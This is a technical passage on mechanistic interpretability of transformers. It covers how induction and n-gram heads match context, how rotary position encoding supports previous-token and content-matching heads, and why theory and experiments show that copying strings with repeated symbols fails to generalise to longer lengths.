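In a narrower test that restricted only the queries and keys, the three-token window explained 59.5%, compared with 52.5% for the one-token match. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well. The extra information probably comes from a first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens.

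The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a closely related experiment on a model with the same layout. The experiment counts only tokens that follow words after which induction tends to help, and measures how much of the induction heads' contribution to the average loss each explanation of the heads restores.

| Information available to the induction heads | Path patching | Causal scrubbing |
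|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% | 35% |
| One token, through any first-layer head | 48.6% | 62% |
| Last three tokens | 55.2% | 76% |

The wider window adds 7 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in the other. The larger gain may reflect the choice of tokens, but the two measures also differ, because gains and losses on different tokens can cancel in an average. Heads with the same numbers have the same roles in both models, which may well be one model, so the experiments are not fully independent.

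In both, the wider window helps less than giving the heads more routes to a single token, so matching on several tokens is a secondary part of what these heads do. The results also do not establish that all three tokens must match. The post suggests, for example, that the extra tokens may help a head decide which earlier tokens are worth copying.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that one of the two induction heads also attends to some earlier tokens without any matching, because they are of a kind that tends to recur, whatever came before them. Accounting for this behavior, which they call parroting, raised the proportion explained from 55.2% to 73.5%.

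### N-gram heads

Models can also develop heads that match two tokens when the training task requires it. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained transformers on sequences of 10 to 20 strings. All the strings in a sequence followed the same randomly generated rules, but each sequence had different rules, so the model had to infer them from the strings it had already read.

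In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the researchers found a circuit that spans three of the layers. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token. Layer 2 writes the identity of the previous token into each position. Layer 3 then copies information from the previous position, so each position receives information about the two tokens before it. The layer 5 head, which the researchers call an n-gram head, attends to tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the latest pair. If the input ends in n h, for example, it attends to every token that followed n h before.

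This circuit reaches further back by stacking previous-token heads in successive layers, whereas the hand-built copying model uses several windowed heads in one layer. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that attention-only transformers with three heads per layer learned to predict each token from the two before it. They first went through long plateaus, using overall token frequencies and then only the latest token. Models with a single attention head never got beyond using the latest token.

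An n-gram head spreads its attention over all earlier matches for a pair of tokens, which lets the model estimate how often each token follows that pair. This is the right approach when the next token is partly random. A copying head, however, must attend to a single match, and averaging over matches would cause errors if a run occurred twice.

The attention patterns alone do not prove that the model uses these counts, so Akyürek and colleagues also compared its predictions with those of simple statistical models. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were closer to those of a 3-gram model (0.21), which predicts each token from the two before it, than to the true probabilities (0.36). A 2-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25), which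 suggests that deeper models match longer runs.

A small network that learned to combine the statistics for single tokens, pairs and triples fit the 12-layer transformer most closely, at 0.16. The transformer therefore seems to blend matches of different lengths instead of relying only on the longest.

### Exact and partial matches

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe how a single head can do this blending. They trained two-layer transformers on random sequences of five symbols in which the probabilities for each symbol depended on the two before it. One first-layer head learned to fetch the token one place back and another the token two places back. The second-layer head then scored each earlier position by how much of its context agreed with the current one:

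weight on a position ∝ e^(β₁ × a₁ + β₂ × a₂)

Here a₁ is 1 if the most recent tokens agree and 0 otherwise, and a₂ is defined the same way for the tokens just before them. The strengths β₁ and β₂ are learned in training. If both are very large, only exact matches count. With moderate values, partial matches also get some weight, which helps when the exact pair has rarely or never occurred. In one version of the task, contexts with the same latest token tended to have similar continuations, and the models learned to make β₁ larger than β₂.

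The same formula indicates how a soft match would behave on longer strings. Suppose a copying head compares five letters, each with strength β = 2. The right position gets a relative weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while a random position gets about 3 on average. The right letter's share of the attention is then about 99% in a 50-letter string, 88% at 1,000 letters and 42% at 10,000. A match that looks exact in training therefore becomes visibly soft on longer strings. But as with ordinary dilution, the right letter would usually still rank first even at 10,000 letters.

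Soft matching might also explain why Jelassi and colleagues report that accuracy starts to drop at planted runs of five tokens. A strict five-token rule would fail on nearly all such strings, but a head that also gave a little weight to a sixth token could still get some of them right. This is a conjecture, because the sequences that D'Angelo and colleagues used reward partial matches, unlike exact copying.

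### Evidence from pretrained models

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) looked for context-sensitive matching in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They drew a few random tokens, arranged them into chunks with different orders, and repeated the chunks in a random sequence. A token c might come before a in one chunk and before b in another, so matching one token was not enough to predict the next. The main version used four arrangements of eight tokens, each repeated eight times, for 256 tokens in total.

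All the models learned to predict these sequences from the context alone. Some induction heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to every token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Others, in later layers, learned to favour the tokens from the right kind of chunk. Switching off all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and made the largest much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

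Saanum and colleagues then switched off a single previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context. In the textbook circuit, removing the previous-token head should stop the induction head from finding such tokens at all. The removed head, in the middle of the network, probably passes on information about several earlier tokens, as in the stacked circuit that Akyürek and colleagues found. Other heads could still supply the identity of the previous token. Saanum and colleagues also found signs of the same kind of circuit in four other models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

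This is stronger evidence about internal circuits than the copying tests provide, because it comes from changing the network and observing the effect. However, the sequences were far shorter than the models' context windows, so the experiment does not test length generalisation. It also does not establish that the heads compare literal n-grams. One natural-language prompt mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, returns to the Alamo and ends with "how much I liked San". The words just before the final "San" match neither earlier mention, yet one of the context-sensitive heads attended more to "Antonio". The useful cue was the Alamo, several words back, which a fixed match on the last few tokens would miss.

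## Previous-token heads and induction heads under rotary position encoding

In an induction circuit, the previous-token head needs only relative position and the induction head needs only content, so the position encoding has to support both kinds of attention. The pretrained models in which Saanum and colleagues found context-sensitive induction heads use RoPE for both. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how a trained model does this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, working mainly with Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model with a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Its heads use RoPE's fast rotations to find positions and seem to use the slow ones mostly to match content.

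### The RoPE score

RoPE splits each query and key of dimension d into d/2 pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i, it turns the kth arrow by i × gₖ radians, where

gₖ = 10,000^(−2(k−1)/d)

Gemma 7B has d = 256, which gives 128 pairs. The first turns by 1 radian per token and the last by about 0.0001. The attention score is the sum of the dot products of the turned arrows. For a key m tokens behind the query, it comes to

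score(m) = Σₖ aₖ cos(φₖ − m gₖ)

Here aₖ is the product of the lengths of the query's and key's kth arrows, and φₖ is the angle from one to the other before RoPE turns them. (Models also divide the sum by a constant.) Only the difference m appears, because turning both arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged.

The tokens' vectors set aₖ and φₖ, and distance shifts the angle. Each term peaks where m gₖ equals φₖ, so a head can favour any distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. They also show that random Gaussian queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance. Both results count against the common explanation that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. The fading appears when queries and keys start out aligned, which is unusual in a trained model. RoPE therefore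 does not penalise distant matches the way ALiBi does.

### Building a previous-token head

To build a previous-token head, give every token the same key and give every token the same query, which is the key turned back by one step. Then φₖ = gₖ for every pair, and the score becomes

score(m) = Σₖ aₖ cos((m − 1) gₖ)

At m = 1 every cosine equals 1, so the previous token gets the highest possible score. The tokens' identities don't affect the score, because all the keys are the same.

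Fast rotations separate neighbouring tokens best. One token from the peak, the cosine of the fastest pair drops from 1 to 0.54, while that of the slowest pair hardly changes. But fast rotations also repeat sooner. The fastest pair makes almost exactly seven full turns in 44 radians, so on its own it would score the key 45 tokens back nearly as high as the previous token. The second-fastest pair turns by 0.93 radians per token and points almost the opposite way at that distance, which lowers the distant key's score.

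| Key | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 back | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 back | 0.540 | 0.597 | 0.648 | 0.693 | 0.62 |
| 45 back | 0.9998 | −0.995 | 0.920 | −0.622 | 0.08 |
| 89 back | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.692 | −0.226 | 0.61 |

Two pairs are still not enough, because at 89 tokens back both return to nearly the same angles as at the previous token. Adding the third and fourth pairs lowers that key's score to about that of the previous token's immediate neighbours. Each additional pair removes more of these coincidences, and a head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs.

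Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any maximum length N and any tolerance ε, this construction lets a RoPE head put more than 1 − ε of its attention weight on the previous token at every position up to N. The proof fixes N first, then gives the queries and keys large enough norms to turn a small advantage in angle into a large gap in score.

This order matters for length generalisation because training fixes the lengths of the vectors, and a longer test sequence may contain a closer near-tie than any in training. With a single pair turning at 1 radian per token, aₖ would have to be about 64,000 to give the previous token a lead of 10 over the key 45 back. The same lead over the key 711 back would require an aₖ of more than 5 billion, because 710 radians is within 0.0001 radians of 113 full turns. A head that spreads its weight over many fast pairs avoids such extremes, but the theorem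 does not guarantee that fixed weights will work at every length.

### The previous-token head in Gemma 7B

To find out which rotations Gemma 7B uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each arrow in its queries and keys on ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the query and key arrows' lengths limits how much a pair can contribute to the score, so short arrows mean the model hardly uses that pair. In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest arrows on average. The model used the fast pairs mainly in the first and last layers. The pattern was similar for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, and Llama 3.1 8B also uses the slow pairs more.

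Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast rotations. Head 8 is a previous-token head. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, a pattern the researchers call diagonal. They leave its purpose open.

They then checked whether these heads follow the construction in the theorem. If a query and key align perfectly after rotation, their score reaches the maximum that their lengths allow. Head 5's scores for the current token were about 70% to 80% of this maximum. Over seven tokens, head 8's scores for the previous token were between 18% and 45% of the maximum, and its scores for the current token were near zero. The researchers expected head 8 to fall further short of the maximum, since it has to learn a separate rotation for every pair instead of making queries and keys equal. The results support the general idea, but head 8's queries and keys may also contain much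 that the construction doesn't describe.

Partial alignment may be enough to keep attention on the previous token in long inputs. In all seven cases, the previous token's attention score exceeded the current token's by at least 10.6. If no other token scored higher than the current one, a lead of 10.6 would keep at least 95% of the attention weight on the previous token up to about 2,100 tokens, and at least 83% at the end of Gemma's context window. The published scores cover only the current and previous tokens, so these percentages are estimates of how additional tokens would dilute attention, not measurements of the head on long inputs.

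*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) finds a similar mechanism in other open-source language models. Heads that attend at a fixed offset have queries and keys that are nearly identical across tokens, and the fast and medium-speed rotations produce the attention peak at that offset. These heads keep their pattern on out-of-distribution prompts, but such prompts are not necessarily longer than the training sequences.

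### Previous-token heads on longer sequences

Singh and colleagues trained their tiny heads on 8 to 16 tokens and tested them on longer sequences. The RoPE heads' average attention peaked at the correct offset in every run and at every length up to 48, so the accuracy they lost on longer sequences came from a weaker peak, not a misplaced one. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to shift a whole sequence. RoPE again carried over to longer sequences, while learned absolute positions degraded.

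Heads that fetched the token two or three back largely learned the textbook construction, with queries turned relative to the keys by almost the predicted angle. For the token one back, the average query and key were nearly parallel, so position alone would have favoured the current token. A further term, which depends on the token's content, pushed attention away from the current token. Attention dilutes faster with this looser solution, and the fitted curves imply that at 48 tokens the right token keeps about 54% of the weight at offset one, compared with 73% at offset two.

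They also looked for near-ties in the full set of rotations. When all pairs have equal weight, every key at least four steps away from the peak has a score of at most about 0.8 of the maximum. This agrees with the hand calculation above, in which adding pairs removes coincidences. All of this covers sequences up to three times the training length, over which the previous-token head seems to degrade slowly.

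### Matching content through slow rotations

An induction head needs attention scores that depend on content, regardless of the distance between tokens. RoPE cannot provide this exactly because it rotates every pair of dimensions, but a pair that rotates slowly enough comes close. Barbero and colleagues suspect that this is why the slowest pairs in Gemma 7B have the largest norms. In many heads, the large norms form narrow bands at particular rotation speeds, which they interpret as channels for information about tokens.

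Their clearest example is a head that uses both kinds of rotation. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it defaults to the start-of-text token. Fast pairs detect the apostrophe one position back. One slow pair, the 119th, appears to produce the default. Before the model divides scores by 16, this pair adds about 25 to the score of the start-of-text token and subtracts about 85 from the score of every other token.

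This pair turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or just over a quarter of a turn across the 8,000-token training window. With the paper's average vectors, the RoPE formula gives the start-of-text token a bonus throughout that window, but a penalty beyond about 11,300 tokens. Other tokens get a penalty that becomes a bonus beyond about 12,100 tokens. These exact distances are unreliable because they come from rounded averages for only one pair. But the calculation suggests how a channel that is stable throughout training can reverse at about one and a half times the training window.

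The paper proves a general version of this failure. If a head has only one rotation speed, then on a long enough sequence it cannot reliably put nearly all its weight on a chosen token, wherever that token stands. The argument has three steps:

1. Successive multiples of such a rotation eventually come arbitrarily close to every angle, so some distance makes any given match score negative.
2. Moving the right token to that distance removes its advantage, and moving a wrong token to a favourable distance makes the wrong token score higher.
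3. A token without the highest score can get at most half of the softmax weight.

The proof covers a single pair and the worst arrangement of the tokens. Barbero and colleagues consider this case informative because the bands they observed often concentrate on a single speed. A head with several slow pairs could keep working on longer sequences, and the theorem does not specify how long a sequence must be before a head fails. A pair rotating at 0.0002 radians per token takes about 15,000 tokens to complete half a turn.

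The same reasoning explains why models with longer windows use a larger base than the usual 10,000. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would complete about two turns over Llama 3.1's 128,000-token window. Llama 3.1 uses a base of 500,000, which slows the rotations and so leaves more pairs that barely turn.

### Removing the slowest rotations

If slow pairs carry content, not rotating them should do no harm and could make matching independent of distance. Barbero and colleagues call this p-RoPE. It rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs, so p = 1 is RoPE and p = 0 is NoPE. A single head can then use some pairs for position and others purely for content.

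They trained versions of the smaller Gemma 2B from scratch for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. One set was trained on Wikipedia and the other on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
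| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter removed instead | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations does no harm, which fits the idea that the model does not need them for position. The evidence that it helps is weak, because the gain is about 0.02 on Wikipedia and less than 0.001 on FlanV2, and removing the fastest quarter also slightly beats standard RoPE on Wikipedia. *LeRoPE* (2026) cites follow-up work in which researchers replaced the slowest rotations of trained models with NoPE and lost little performance, which supports the claim that stopping them does no harm.

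These tests do not directly measure length generalisation, because training and evaluation used the same window. Barbero and colleagues expect p-RoPE to help on longer contexts but lacked the resources to test it. There is good reason to expect some benefit. For a head of dimension 256 and a window of 8,192 tokens, 28 of the 128 pairs rotate too slowly to complete a turn in training, and *CoPE* (2026) identifies such pairs as the source of unfamiliar angles on long inputs. Setting p to 0.75 stops 32 pairs from rotating, including all 28 of these.

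A similar idea might explain why randomised positions help. Barbero and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model which sees the same text with different gaps between position numbers has to become less sensitive to distance, and can do so most easily by using the slowest rotations.

### Can NoPE build a previous-token head?

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a NoPE head cannot learn a previous-token pattern. This appears to conflict with the copying experiments, in which NoPE models learned to copy and did better than RoPE models on longer strings.

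The proof uses a sequence of three tokens, a start token followed by two As. Without a position encoding, the two As have identical keys, so the query at the third position gives them equal scores. Each therefore gets less than half the attention weight, whereas a previous-token head should put nearly all of it on the first A.

The argument works because the two As have identical vectors, which is true only at the input to the first layer. If a first-layer head attends evenly to every token so far, the start token makes up half of its output at position 2 and a third at position 3. The two As then have different vectors, so a head in the next layer can tell them apart. The theorem rules out one head working alone, but Barbero and colleagues say it does not cover several heads in sequence.

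So the results are compatible, and the difference is in how many layers induction needs. Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, which a model without a position encoding (NoPE) could not produce. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) shows that a three-layer NoPE transformer can perform induction, one layer more than the usual circuit needs. The NoPE models that learned to copy had 12 layers, more than enough for the extra step.

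Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that NoPE can recover positions, but trained models may not do it well. The proof relies on a feed-forward network's ability to approximate any function, which Barbero and colleagues regard as a practical limitation. The position signal also weakens as the sequence gets longer.

This suggests that the two encodings have different weak points. Finding the previous token becomes harder late in a long sequence with NoPE, but is the same task at every position with RoPE. Content matching changes with distance under RoPE but not under NoPE. This difference could help explain why NoPE and RoPE lose accuracy at such different rates, though no experiment described here has tested this by separating the two heads.

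### Absolute positions inside the circuit

Absolute position vectors can weaken the previous-token head even inside the training window. Wang and Sato trained two-layer transformers on 256-token sequences in which each trigger token was always followed by the same token within a sequence, so an induction circuit can predict what follows when a trigger appears again.

With absolute positions, the first layer has to learn a separate association for every position: position 2 attends to 1, position 3 to 2, and so on. An earlier theorem by Bietti and colleagues, which Wang and Sato build on, gives the strength of each association after one step of gradient descent. For position t it is roughly proportional to

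(1/t) × (1 − 1/t) × (probability that the first trigger is at position t − 1)

Late positions are at a disadvantage for two reasons. The first two factors together are about ten times smaller at position 200 than at position 20, and a sequence is unlikely to reach position 200 without a trigger. With a relative encoding, the model only has to learn the association with "one back", and every position in the sequence contributes to learning it.

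The trained models behaved as this analysis predicts. With relative positions, the first layer stored over 90% of the desired associations. With absolute positions, it failed to store most of the associations beyond position 128, even though training had covered all 256 positions. The model with absolute positions can therefore miss the pattern if a trigger first appears in the second half of the sequence.

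The failure in Wang and Sato's experiment came from position vectors that had too little training, whereas Singh and colleagues describe a failure in which vectors beyond the training window had none. Wang and Sato's induction circuit therefore stopped working before the end of the nominal window, and a test of length generalisation that starts at the end of the window would locate the failure too late in the sequence.

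The relative encoding in that study is also simpler than RoPE: it adds a vector for each distance to the keys, and the model learns to associate the "one back" vector with each token in the vocabulary. Wang and Sato note that the circuit does not activate for tokens not covered in training, whereas a model with absolute positions could still attend to the previous token. A RoPE head whose queries and keys are the same for all tokens would not have this problem.

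Training on longer sequences also increases the number of sequences needed to learn the previous-token pattern. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single softmax head that learns to attend one token back, with a separate random vector for each position. For sequences of length L, the number of training sequences the head needs grows roughly as L(ln L)², so going from 50 to 1,000 tokens would multiply it by about 60. The head attends evenly to all positions until the number of training sequences passes this threshold, then jumps to the correct pattern. The theory covers learning at a given length and does not test the head on longer sequences. Its dependence on L may not hold for RoPE, which applies the same rule at every position.

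### Which head fails when a RoPE model copies?

Evidence on individual heads suggests that the induction head contributes more than the previous-token head to RoPE's poor results on longer copies. Only the induction head has to work at new distances when the string gets longer. This is an inference, because the copying experiments did not examine the two heads separately, and Singh and colleagues leave the full induction circuit for later work.

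The slow drift in Gemma 7B cannot be the whole explanation, because it becomes serious only after thousands of tokens, whereas the RoPE model of Jelassi and colleagues had trouble with strings of a few hundred letters at most. Going from 50 letters to 1,000 would barely affect a head that matched content only through the slowest rotations. The table shows how much of an initially perfect match remains at each distance.

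| Rotation per token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 radians | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 radians | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.540 |
| 0.01 radians | 0.878 | 0.540 | −0.839 |

At 50 tokens all three speeds still give a usable match, so training on short strings does little to favour the slowest pairs. A head that relies on medium ones will copy perfectly in training and then fail on longer strings. Packing several strings into one window may favour medium speeds, since they help keep the head from matching similar letters in strings farther back. Gemma 7B was trained on 8,000-token sequences, which favour using slow rotations for content much more strongly. If this explanation is right, p-RoPE or a larger base should help copying only when the head moves its matching to the slow or unrotated pairs.

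Fast rotations cause a further problem if the induction head has not eliminated them. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that over a long range of distances, their total contribution behaves like random noise with an average near zero. This noise can reverse a head's preference between two keys, which the paper calls semantic reversal. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each key, and the right letter leads by 4 on content. Any one wrong letter then has about a 0.2% chance of scoring higher than the right one. This will rarely happen among 50 letters, but among 1,000, about two wrong letters will score higher. Unlike in dilution, a wrong letter then has the highest score.

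Wu and colleagues also define a second failure, positional insensitivity, in which moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the head to distinguish neighbouring tokens. Across 49 long-context task settings, semantic reversal was the main failure in reasoning tasks, and positional insensitivity was the main failure in retrieval tasks. Copying resembles retrieval more than reasoning, so positional insensitivity could contribute to copying failures alongside errors in content matching. However, Wu and colleagues measured pretrained models on standard benchmarks and did not isolate the heads of an induction circuit.

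The same paper proves a limit on doing both jobs at once. Suppressing fast rotations protects a head's preference between tokens but makes it less sensitive to position, and strengthening them does the reverse. Under certain conditions, no setting of this balance meets both requirements for a given comparison of scores once the context exceeds some length. An induction circuit can partly avoid this limit because it divides the work between two heads. Wu and colleagues recommend designs that give heads complementary roles. They also adjusted the strength of the fast rotations in existing models without further training. The largest accuracy gains they observed were 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

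A third possibility is that the component that fails is neither the previous-token head nor the induction head. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* shows attention maps for its small RoPE copying model, which has two heads in the first layer and one in the second. Some first-layer attention goes to a fixed distance back, as a previous-token head's would, and some goes to the special tokens marking the boundary between the source and the copy, which would let the model compute how far along it is. The paper attributes the failure on longer strings to the attention on boundary tokens, because the distances to those tokens exceed those in training.

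The paper also proves that a two-layer RoPE transformer can copy any two-symbol string by position alone, up to a length that increases with the size of its weights. However, training leads to a different solution. Training on two-symbol strings strongly favors tracking position. Training on strings of 26 random letters favors it less, so the resulting model's errors on long strings may have a different cause.

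Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by intervening on a model as it processes a string longer than any in training. They could first force the previous-token heads to attend exactly one token back and see whether copying recovers. If it doesn't, they could remove the rotation from the induction heads' scores or fix it at the value for a distance seen in training. None of the papers discussed here reports this experiment on a copying model.

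## Why repeated symbols break copying at new lengths

In the string a b a c, the letter a is followed once by b and once by c, so an induction head that matches one token finds both continuations. Matching two tokens removes the ambiguity here, but longer strings will contain repeated pairs, and still longer ones will contain repeated triples. A trained model cannot increase the number of tokens it matches as strings get longer.

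### Why longer keys only postpone the problem

A string of L symbols contains L − n + 1 windows of n consecutive symbols, and an alphabet of D symbols allows only Dⁿ different windows. Once a string has more than Dⁿ windows, at least one must occur twice. With two letters and n = 5, there are 32 possible windows, so any string of 37 letters, which has 33 windows, must repeat at least one.

| Key length n | Longest possible string without a repeated window, two letters | The same for 26 letters |
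|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 10 | 17,578 |
| 5 | 36 | 11,881,380 |
| 10 | 1,033 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

Most strings repeat a window long before this limit. A random string of 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet contains, on average, almost four matching pairs of five-letter windows.

A repeated window causes an error only if its occurrences have different followers. In a run of one letter, every window repeats, but the next letter is always the same until the string ends and the model has to stop. If the end of the string counts as a follower, every string with more than Dⁿ windows contains a window with two different followers. Such a string must repeat some window, and if each window always had the same follower, the string would cycle forever after the first repeat. A lookup that uses only the last n tokens therefore makes at least one mistake on every such string, either by choosing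 a wrong letter or by stopping in the wrong place.

To work at all lengths, the key has to grow with the string. In a string of length L over an alphabet of D symbols, some key must repeat unless keys are at least about log L / log D symbols long. About twice that length is enough for random strings, but repetitive strings need much longer keys. In a run of one letter, for example, a key shorter than the run doesn't determine how many letters remain.

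The hash-based construction of Jelassi and colleagues handles longer strings by using a wider model for each larger n, but a trained model has one set of weights, so its key is limited.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Transformers extend some tasks to longer inputs easily and others hardly at all, and the effect of repeated symbols on copying is one example. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to predict which tasks will extend. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP program can apply the same function at every position, or let each position select earlier positions by comparing keys with queries and then combine their values. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

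RASP allows programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn, such as ones that divide a position number by two. The restricted version, RASP-L, permits only simple operations on positions. A program can compare two positions or move one place forward or back, but it can't add or subtract positions.

According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalise to new lengths under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to perform the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for it, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. Varied data matters for copying because, if every training string had the same length, a head could copy perfectly by attending a fixed number of places back, which would fail at any other length. Zhou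 and colleagues saw no length generalisation in a related task, counting from one number to another, when all the training sequences had the same length.

A very short RASP-L program can copy a string of unique tokens by applying an induction head to the current token. If symbols repeat, the program would have to find the source position by subtracting the string's length from the current position, which RASP-L does not allow.

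Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with learned absolute positions on strings of every length up to a maximum, then tested them on strings of 50 tokens. Models trained on strings of up to 40 unique tokens copied the 50-token strings perfectly, but models failed to generalise to longer strings when the strings contained only two symbols.

The researchers packed several examples into each context and shifted them at random, so the test strings were longer than the training length but used only trained positions. These models therefore avoided the problem of untrained position vectors that Singh and colleagues describe. The increase from 40 to 50 tokens is also small, so the failure on two symbols is more informative than the success on unique tokens.

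Work on addition suggests a way around this restriction. Zhou and colleagues placed a marker before each digit, using the same marker for corresponding digits of the two numbers and the answer. When the answer was also written in reverse, most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chain of carries. The markers let a model find the right digits by matching content instead of calculating positions. They should also help with copying, because a string with a different marker before each symbol has no ambiguous matches. However, the number of available markers then limits the string's length.

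Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a predictive tool and do not claim that trained weights resemble the RASP-L program. RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. This limited the conjecture's use for predicting failures.

### Limit Transformers

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2025) replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised form of training. The theorem relies on the Limit Transformer, a mathematical object with unlimited context and parameters of bounded precision. Nobody trains a Limit Transformer; it represents the single algorithm that ordinary transformers with longer and longer contexts may all implement.

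Its attention scores have two parts:

score = (match between the vectors at positions i and j) + φ(j, i)

The function φ depends only on the two positions. If it could be anything, it could direct a head to any source position, so the theorem imposes two conditions:

- PERIODIC: the position vectors repeat after some fixed number of places.
- LOCAL: φ depends only on the distance between the two positions, and is zero beyond some fixed distance.

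Under these conditions, a head can use position to attend to the previous token or to every third token, but it cannot use position to pick out one token 1,000 places back. To find a distant token, the head has to match that token's content.

In the idealised training, for each length n, the learner considers transformers with a context window of n and keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. The complexity score rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention scores that depend only on position, summed over all distances. Without this penalty, a transformer could fit all the short inputs and still attend to arbitrary places at distances that never occurred in training.

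The main result, Theorem 7, is that two statements are equivalent:

1. A Limit Transformer that is PERIODIC and LOCAL can perform the task.
2. As n grows, the complexity of the chosen transformers stays bounded, and beyond some n they are all correct on every input of up to n tokens, twice the length they had to fit.

The proof that the first statement implies the second works by elimination. Bounded complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each incorrect one makes a mistake on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake from every incorrect algorithm, only correct ones remain.

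### Why induction qualifies

The two-layer induction circuit meets both conditions. In the first layer, φ is 1 at a distance of one and 0 everywhere else, which makes a previous-token head. The second layer matches content without using position. If the current token has occurred several times, the circuit predicts each continuation in proportion to how often it followed that token. If every token is unique, each has only one continuation, so the circuit copies the string.

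Huang and colleagues also give a simple way to check whether a task qualifies. C-RASP is a small programming language in which programs count the positions that satisfy a condition and compare the counts. C-RASP[pos] adds local and periodic tests of position. Every program in it translates into a Limit Transformer that meets both conditions, so writing a program establishes the guarantee. Induction for one pair of tokens, a followed by b, takes three steps:

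1. Mark each position that holds b and comes right after an a.
2. Count the marked positions so far.
3. If the current token is a and the count is at least 1, predict b.

The full program needs these steps for every pair of tokens, and the number of pairs depends on the alphabet but not on the length of the string. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies this approach to retrieval and also tests such predictions on pretrained models. A C-RASP[pos] program can find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a given token if that occurrence is unique, but no such program can find the token that followed the last of several occurrences. The guarantee for new lengths therefore does not cover a model that handles repeated tokens by following the most recent match.

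The theorem that guarantees copying for strings of unique tokens assumes a fixed alphabet, so it only covers strings no longer than that alphabet. The induction rule, however, works on texts of any length if each token's continuation is clear.

### Why copying arbitrary strings does not qualify

The impossibility proof bounds how much information a Limit Transformer can carry from the first half of its input to the second. Suppose Alice knows the first N tokens and Bob has to compute everything the model does after those tokens. If the model is PERIODIC and LOCAL, Alice needs to send Bob only about C log N bits, where C depends on the model but not on N.

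A small number of bits is enough because a head can distinguish distant tokens only by their content and their place in a repeating pattern. The tokens in the first half therefore fall into a fixed number of groups, and a head in the second half can read only one combined value for each group. Sending that value takes about log N bits, however many tokens the group contains.

If the model could copy any string, Bob could use Alice's message to reconstruct the whole first half. A string of 1,000 letters from a two-letter alphabet contains 1,000 bits, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10, so C would have to be at least 100. For a million letters it would have to be about 50,000, so no fixed C is enough for every length.

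The strings a b a a and a a b a both start and end with a, and both contain the pairs ab, ba and aa exactly once. A model whose summary contained only these facts could not determine which string to write. Longer windows distinguish these two strings, but by the pigeonhole argument, any fixed window eventually fails on longer strings. When no token repeats, the pairs determine the whole string because each token has only one possible successor.

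### How well the theory predicts the experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with APE and NoPE on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 tokens. They placed each input at a random offset within the context to train all the position vectors. A test string counted as correct only if every output token was right. The models copied longer strings well when all the tokens were unique and poorly when tokens could repeat, as the theory predicts.

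The training settings were chosen because they worked well up to length 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 are a real test. This selection favours success on longer strings, but the models with repeated tokens still failed.

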